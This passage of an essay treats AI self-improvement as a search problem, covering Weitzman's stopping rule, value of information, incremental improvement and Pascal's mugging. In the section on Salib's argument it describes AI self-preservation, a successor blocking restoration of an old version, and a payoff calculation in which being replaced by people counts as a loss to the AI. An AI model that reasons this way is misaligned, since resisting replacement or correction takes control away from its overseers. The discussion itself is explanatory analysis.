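A new ability that the benchmark doesn't measure is harder still. An edit that made a programming agent better at planning laboratory experiments would probably leave its SWE-bench score unchanged, and could lower it. The Darwin Gödel Machine would keep such an agent in its archive as long as the agent could still edit code, but would rarely select it as a parent.

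## Deciding whether to seek a gain that cannot be forecast

A system that cannot forecast what a search will find can still decide whether to run another trial. If it keeps only the best result, it just needs to know the average amount by which the next trial will beat the best result so far, counting a trial that doesn't beat it as zero.

### When to stop searching

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora in front of a row of closed boxes. Each contains a prize of unknown size, and she pays a fee for every box she opens. She may stop at any time, but she keeps only the best prize she has found. If all the boxes are alike, she should open another whenever

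average of max(x − b, 0) > c

where x is the next prize, b is the best so far and c is the fee. She needs to look only one box ahead. Her best prize can only get better, so the expected improvement can only fall, and if the next box isn't worth its fee, no later one will be.

Now take a system whose trials score 10 on average and cost 0.5 each, and whose best score so far is 40. Whether it should continue depends on the tail:

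| | Exponential tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a score above x | e^(−x/10) | (5/x)², for x of at least 5 |
| Chance of beating 40 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Average gain if it does | 10 | 40 |
| Expected improvement | 0.18 | 0.625 |
| Score at which to stop | 30 | 50 |

With the exponential tail, the system should stop, and it should already have stopped when it first scored above 30. With the Pareto tail, it is slightly less likely to beat 40 but would gain four times as much if it did, so it should continue.

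This system could tell the two cases apart from its ordinary results, because the Pareto distribution never gives a score below 5 and the exponential one does so 39% of the time. That won't always be possible. As Weitzman points out, only prizes above the stopping point affect the rule, and past scores may not help predict those. If the chance of beating 40 is 1 in 64, another trial is worthwhile only if the average gain from beating it is more than 32.

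When the boxes differ, Pandora should calculate a stopping point for each one and open the box with the highest stopping point first. This can favour long shots. In Weitzman's example, a company looks for a cheaper way to make a product. Research on one process costs 15 and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Research on the other costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Without the delays and interest that Weitzman includes, the safe process is worth 62.5 on its own and the long shot only 28. But the company does better by trying the long shot first (78 on average) than by starting with the safe process (75), because a success makes the other project unnecessary and a failure leaves it available. If the company can afford only one project, it should choose the safe one.

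### Learning during the search

Pandora knows how the prizes are distributed, so failures never change her mind. If each trial has a 2% chance of a gain worth 40 and costs 0.5, she should keep going even after a thousand failures. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, finds it absurd to assume that shoppers know the distribution of prices. His shoppers pay to visit each shop and learn about prices as they go. In general, those who keep finding high prices become discouraged and accept a price they would have refused earlier, so every search ends after a limited number of shops.

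A system looking for a gain worth 40 can do the same with Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). If each trial uses resources worth 0.5, the system should continue while 40/(n + 2) is greater than 0.5 and give up after 78 failures. It has to estimate what the gain is worth, but not how long the search will take.

When a system learns what scores are possible as it searches, a better result can also be a reason to continue. Suppose it believes that either all designs score 10, or 99% of them score 100 and the rest score 20. It should stop if its first trial scores 10, because no design scores higher, but try again if the trial scores 20, because most designs score 100. No single threshold for stopping gives both answers, since a score of 20 meets any threshold that a score of 10 meets. However, *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam,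 1999) shows that simple thresholds remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

Developers who have a language model write several answers and keep the best must decide when to stop generating more. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) use the scores so far to estimate a threshold, deliberately setting it high, and stop once an answer's score exceeds it. Their method matched the quality of choosing the best from a fixed number of answers while generating 15–35% fewer. But their guarantee requires the scores to come from a known family of distributions, such as the exponential. If the scores could follow any distribution, no stopping rule could guarantee a limited loss compared with a searcher who knows the distribution.

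### Free information and costly thinking

A system can also gather information before it commits. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already sketched the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024).

The puzzle-solving program illustrates the theorem. It has 100 hours and can spend 20 of them on a search that may double its speed. The chance of success is equally likely to be 45% or 5%, which averages 25%, so the expected total is 100 puzzles with or without the search. Suppose a free test can reveal the true chance before the program decides. If the chance is 45%, the program searches, and the expected total is 80 × 1.45 = 116 puzzles. If the chance is 5%, it skips the search and solves 100. The expected total before the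 test is therefore 108 puzzles, compared with 100 if there were no test.

In general,

sum over e of P(e) × max over a of U(a, e) ≥ max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × U(a, e)]

where e is a possible test result, P(e) is its probability, and U(a, e) is the expected utility of action a after that result. On the left, the agent chooses the best action for each result. On the right, it chooses one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent is still free to choose the same action every time.

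"Free" here means that the test uses no resources, including time. If the test takes the program 5 hours, its expected total is about 102 puzzles solved, and if the test takes 10 hours, only about 96. The program should therefore skip any test longer than about six and a half hours. Calculating this limit also takes time, as does deciding whether to calculate it, so at some point the program has to act on a rough guess.

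Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies two more assumptions. One is that the test doesn't change what it tests. Lighting a match to check that it works, as Costello does in an Abbott and Costello film, uses up the match. A system that runs an improved version of itself to see whether it is safe may have a similar problem. The other assumption is that the agent knows it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

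An accurate observation may still mislead an agent that satisfies these conditions. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and an observer who can locate the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on an even number, and loses. The same happens at every position, so the observer would do better not to look. The example is controversial because it works only if people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received.

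New concepts cause a more basic difficulty, because Good's formula uses the same list of actions and outcomes before and after the test, and an agent can't list actions it has not yet conceived. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to learning by thought alone, and even to observations of an unexpected kind, provided that the agent trusts its future probabilities. But an agent can't trust its future probability for a statement it has no concepts to express.

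The reasoning behind the theorem still partly applies, since an agent that gains a new concept can usually still take its old actions. The reasoning fails if the concept changes the agent's goals or leads it to choose worse. For example, a patient who hears of a rare side effect for the first time may overestimate the danger and refuse a useful drug.

Information about familiar possibilities may also be worth less to an agent that has overlooked important ones. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) proves that these two values add up to a constant, so the more awareness is worth, the less information is worth. The agent can't calculate either value correctly by itself, because that requires knowing which possibilities it has missed.

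### Small steps

A system can avoid much of this difficulty by taking steps small enough to foresee and test. If the puzzle-solving program has T hours left, a step that takes h hours and raises its speed by a fraction g is worthwhile when

T > h × (1 + g) / g

A step that takes one hour and adds 5% is worth taking only if T is more than 21 hours. A program with 100 hours should therefore improve itself for 79 hours and solve puzzles for the last 21, which yields about 990 puzzles instead of 100. If each gain is 95% as large as the one before, the program should stop improving itself after 26 steps, and it solves about 153 puzzles.

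Whichever of these cases applies, the program can measure each gain, use it to predict the next, and stop when another step is no longer worthwhile. A wrong prediction wastes about an hour, while a program that spends 50 hours pursuing a single large gain may lose half of its time.

Small steps can also lead a searcher to things it could not have conceived of beforehand. In the 1670s the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek made lenses that magnified more than almost anyone else's. Anybody could have described the gain in magnification, but through the lenses he saw single-celled organisms, which nobody had seen before. Biologists could then ask questions that no one could have asked earlier. The benefit came slowly, since it took about two centuries to establish that some of these organisms cause disease.

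Propeller aircraft show how the strategy can stop producing gains. Engineers kept making them faster until the blade tips approached the speed of sound, where propellers lose efficiency. In 1939 a piston-engined plane reached 755 km/h, a record for such planes that stood for 30 years. A jet flew at more than 970 km/h in 1945. But early jet engines burned far more fuel and wore out quickly, so engineers who insisted on an immediate improvement in every respect would have rejected them.

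The strategy therefore reaches a large gain if every step on some path to it saves more time than it takes and the gains don't shrink too fast. It fails if, for example, three changes that bring no benefit on their own have to come before a fourth that doubles the program's speed. All four together would take 4 hours and raise the total from 100 puzzles to 192, but a program that looks only one step ahead never makes the first change.

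One remedy is to keep some designs that do not look better yet, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive. Another is to reserve a fixed share of resources for searches that no forecast supports. If the program spends 10 of its 100 hours this way, it solves at most 10 fewer puzzles. It solves more puzzles on average if the search has more than about a 1.2% chance of finding a method that is ten times as fast.

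### Reasons not to proceed

A search can have a good expected return and still not be the best use of the resources. Kruel suggested that a system might do better to buy sensors. Sometimes it does better to wait. If a search would take ten years on today's computers and computers double in speed every two years, a system that waits four years to start will finish six and a half years from now, and it can spend the first four years on something else.

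A small risk of disaster can also outweigh a good expected return. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a chance q that opening a box causes an accident that destroys all the prizes and ends the search. The searcher should then continue only if

(1 − q) × expected improvement − q × best so far > cost

In the Pareto example, this condition is (1 − q) × 0.625 − 40q > 0.5, so a risk of about 0.3% per trial reverses the decision. Such a small risk is enough because each trial brings an average net gain of only 0.125 but endangers the 40 that the system already has.

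For an AI, the disaster could be the improved version itself. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues as follows:

1. A highly capable AI can have almost any goal, and most goals give it reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
2. A more capable AI with different goals is therefore a threat to whoever built it, including another AI.
3. An AI can't reliably pass its goals on to a successor, for much the same reasons that people can't reliably give theirs to an AI.
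4. So an AI that understands this has reason not to improve itself until it can solve the problem in step 3.

Step 3 can hold even if an AI trains its successor with the same reward that people used to train it. An AI that people reward for making paper clips may learn to value bending metal. Its successor may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. People would get more paper clips, but the successor would be a failure by the first AI's standards. Salib cites a real case in which an AI in a game earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were always scarce during training, so it learned to collect every key it could. When researchers gave it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

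Salib expects AI systems to be able to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to control a successor's goals. If so, progress should level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Progress has not levelled off since 2024, and AI now does much of the programming in AI research. But this hardly tests the prediction, because companies, not AI systems, decide what research to do.

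Many improvements, such as faster chips, more memory or a better search engine, may leave a system's goals alone. Salib considers better hardware relatively safe but a limited form of self-improvement, and thinks that even a large increase in speed could change what a system values. A system could also make changes gradually and keep a backup, but the backup may not help, since a successor with new goals would have reason to prevent anyone from restoring the old version.

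The stronger reply is that a risk is sometimes worth taking. Suppose the system's present prospects are worth 1, a successor with the same goals is worth G, and a successor with different goals is worth 0. Creating a successor is then worthwhile when p × G > 1, where p is the chance that the goals survive. If G is 10, p must exceed 10%. If there is also a 50% chance that people will otherwise replace the system with one that has different goals, the threshold falls to 5%. But if the system already achieves 98% of what it could ever achieve, p must exceed 98%. Salib's argument is therefore most convincing for systems that have limited goals and face little risk from waiting.

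### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

In that calculation, a large enough G makes almost any p acceptable. The puzzle-solving program has the same problem when it considers a 10-hour search. It assigns a 99% chance to finding nothing, which leaves time for 90 puzzles, and a 1% chance to a tenfold speed-up, which yields 900. The average is 89.1 + 9 = 98.1, fewer than it would solve by starting work at once, so it should not search. Then it includes a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a trillion times faster, which adds 90,000 puzzles to the average and makes the search look hundreds of times better than starting at once.

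Nearly all of the sum comes from an outcome that will almost certainly not happen. The program also has no good reason to set the probability of that outcome at one in a billion. At one in a trillion, the outcome still adds 90 puzzles and the search looks worthwhile. At one in a quadrillion, it adds 0.09 and the program should decline. Experience can't settle which probability is right, because it would take about three billion failed searches to rule out a one-in-a-billion chance with 95% confidence. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

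Limiting the payoff is the most convincing remedy when the limit is real. If only a million puzzles exist, the trillionfold speed-up adds just 0.001 to the average. For a goal without a natural limit, someone has to choose a cap, and a system close to its cap will have little incentive to seek further gains, however large.

Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than about 1 in 10,000 as impossible. But the result then depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. A 1 in 5,000 chance of success counts, but if someone divides it into ten ways of succeeding, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance, the rule ignores them all. The rule is also dangerous for repeated decisions. Someone who ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster 20,000 times has a 63% chance of suffering at least one.

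A third approach is to assign lower probabilities to larger payoffs. If the chance of a payoff above x falls as 1/x², as in the Pareto example, the largest payoffs add little to the expected improvement. If it falls only as 1/x, the expected improvement is infinite however good the best result so far is, so a searcher following Weitzman's rule never stops and never collects anything. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, note that no optimal rule exists for distributions like this. Past gains may not show which case applies.

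The enormous gains might also cancel out, since the program could find the trillionfold method by chance while solving puzzles. They cancel only if solving puzzles is almost exactly as likely to turn up the method as searching for it. If searching raises the probability by just one in a trillion, the difference is still worth about 90 puzzles.

Some philosophers accept that tiny chances should sometimes decide a choice, because every alternative seems to have a strange consequence too. Someone could be offered a series of trades, each of which lowers the chance of winning by 1% of its present value and makes the prize a thousand times larger. Each trade looks good, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about two in a billion. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to refuse a trade that looks just as good as the one before.

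A fixed budget for long shots avoids having to choose a tiny probability, but expected utility does not justify it. If the chance of finding the trillionfold speed-up were proportional to the time spent searching, the program would maximise the expected number of puzzles solved by searching for 50 of its 100 hours. Someone who limits the search to 10 hours is refusing to stake more than that on a probability they don't trust. If the search fails, the program still solves 90 puzzles.
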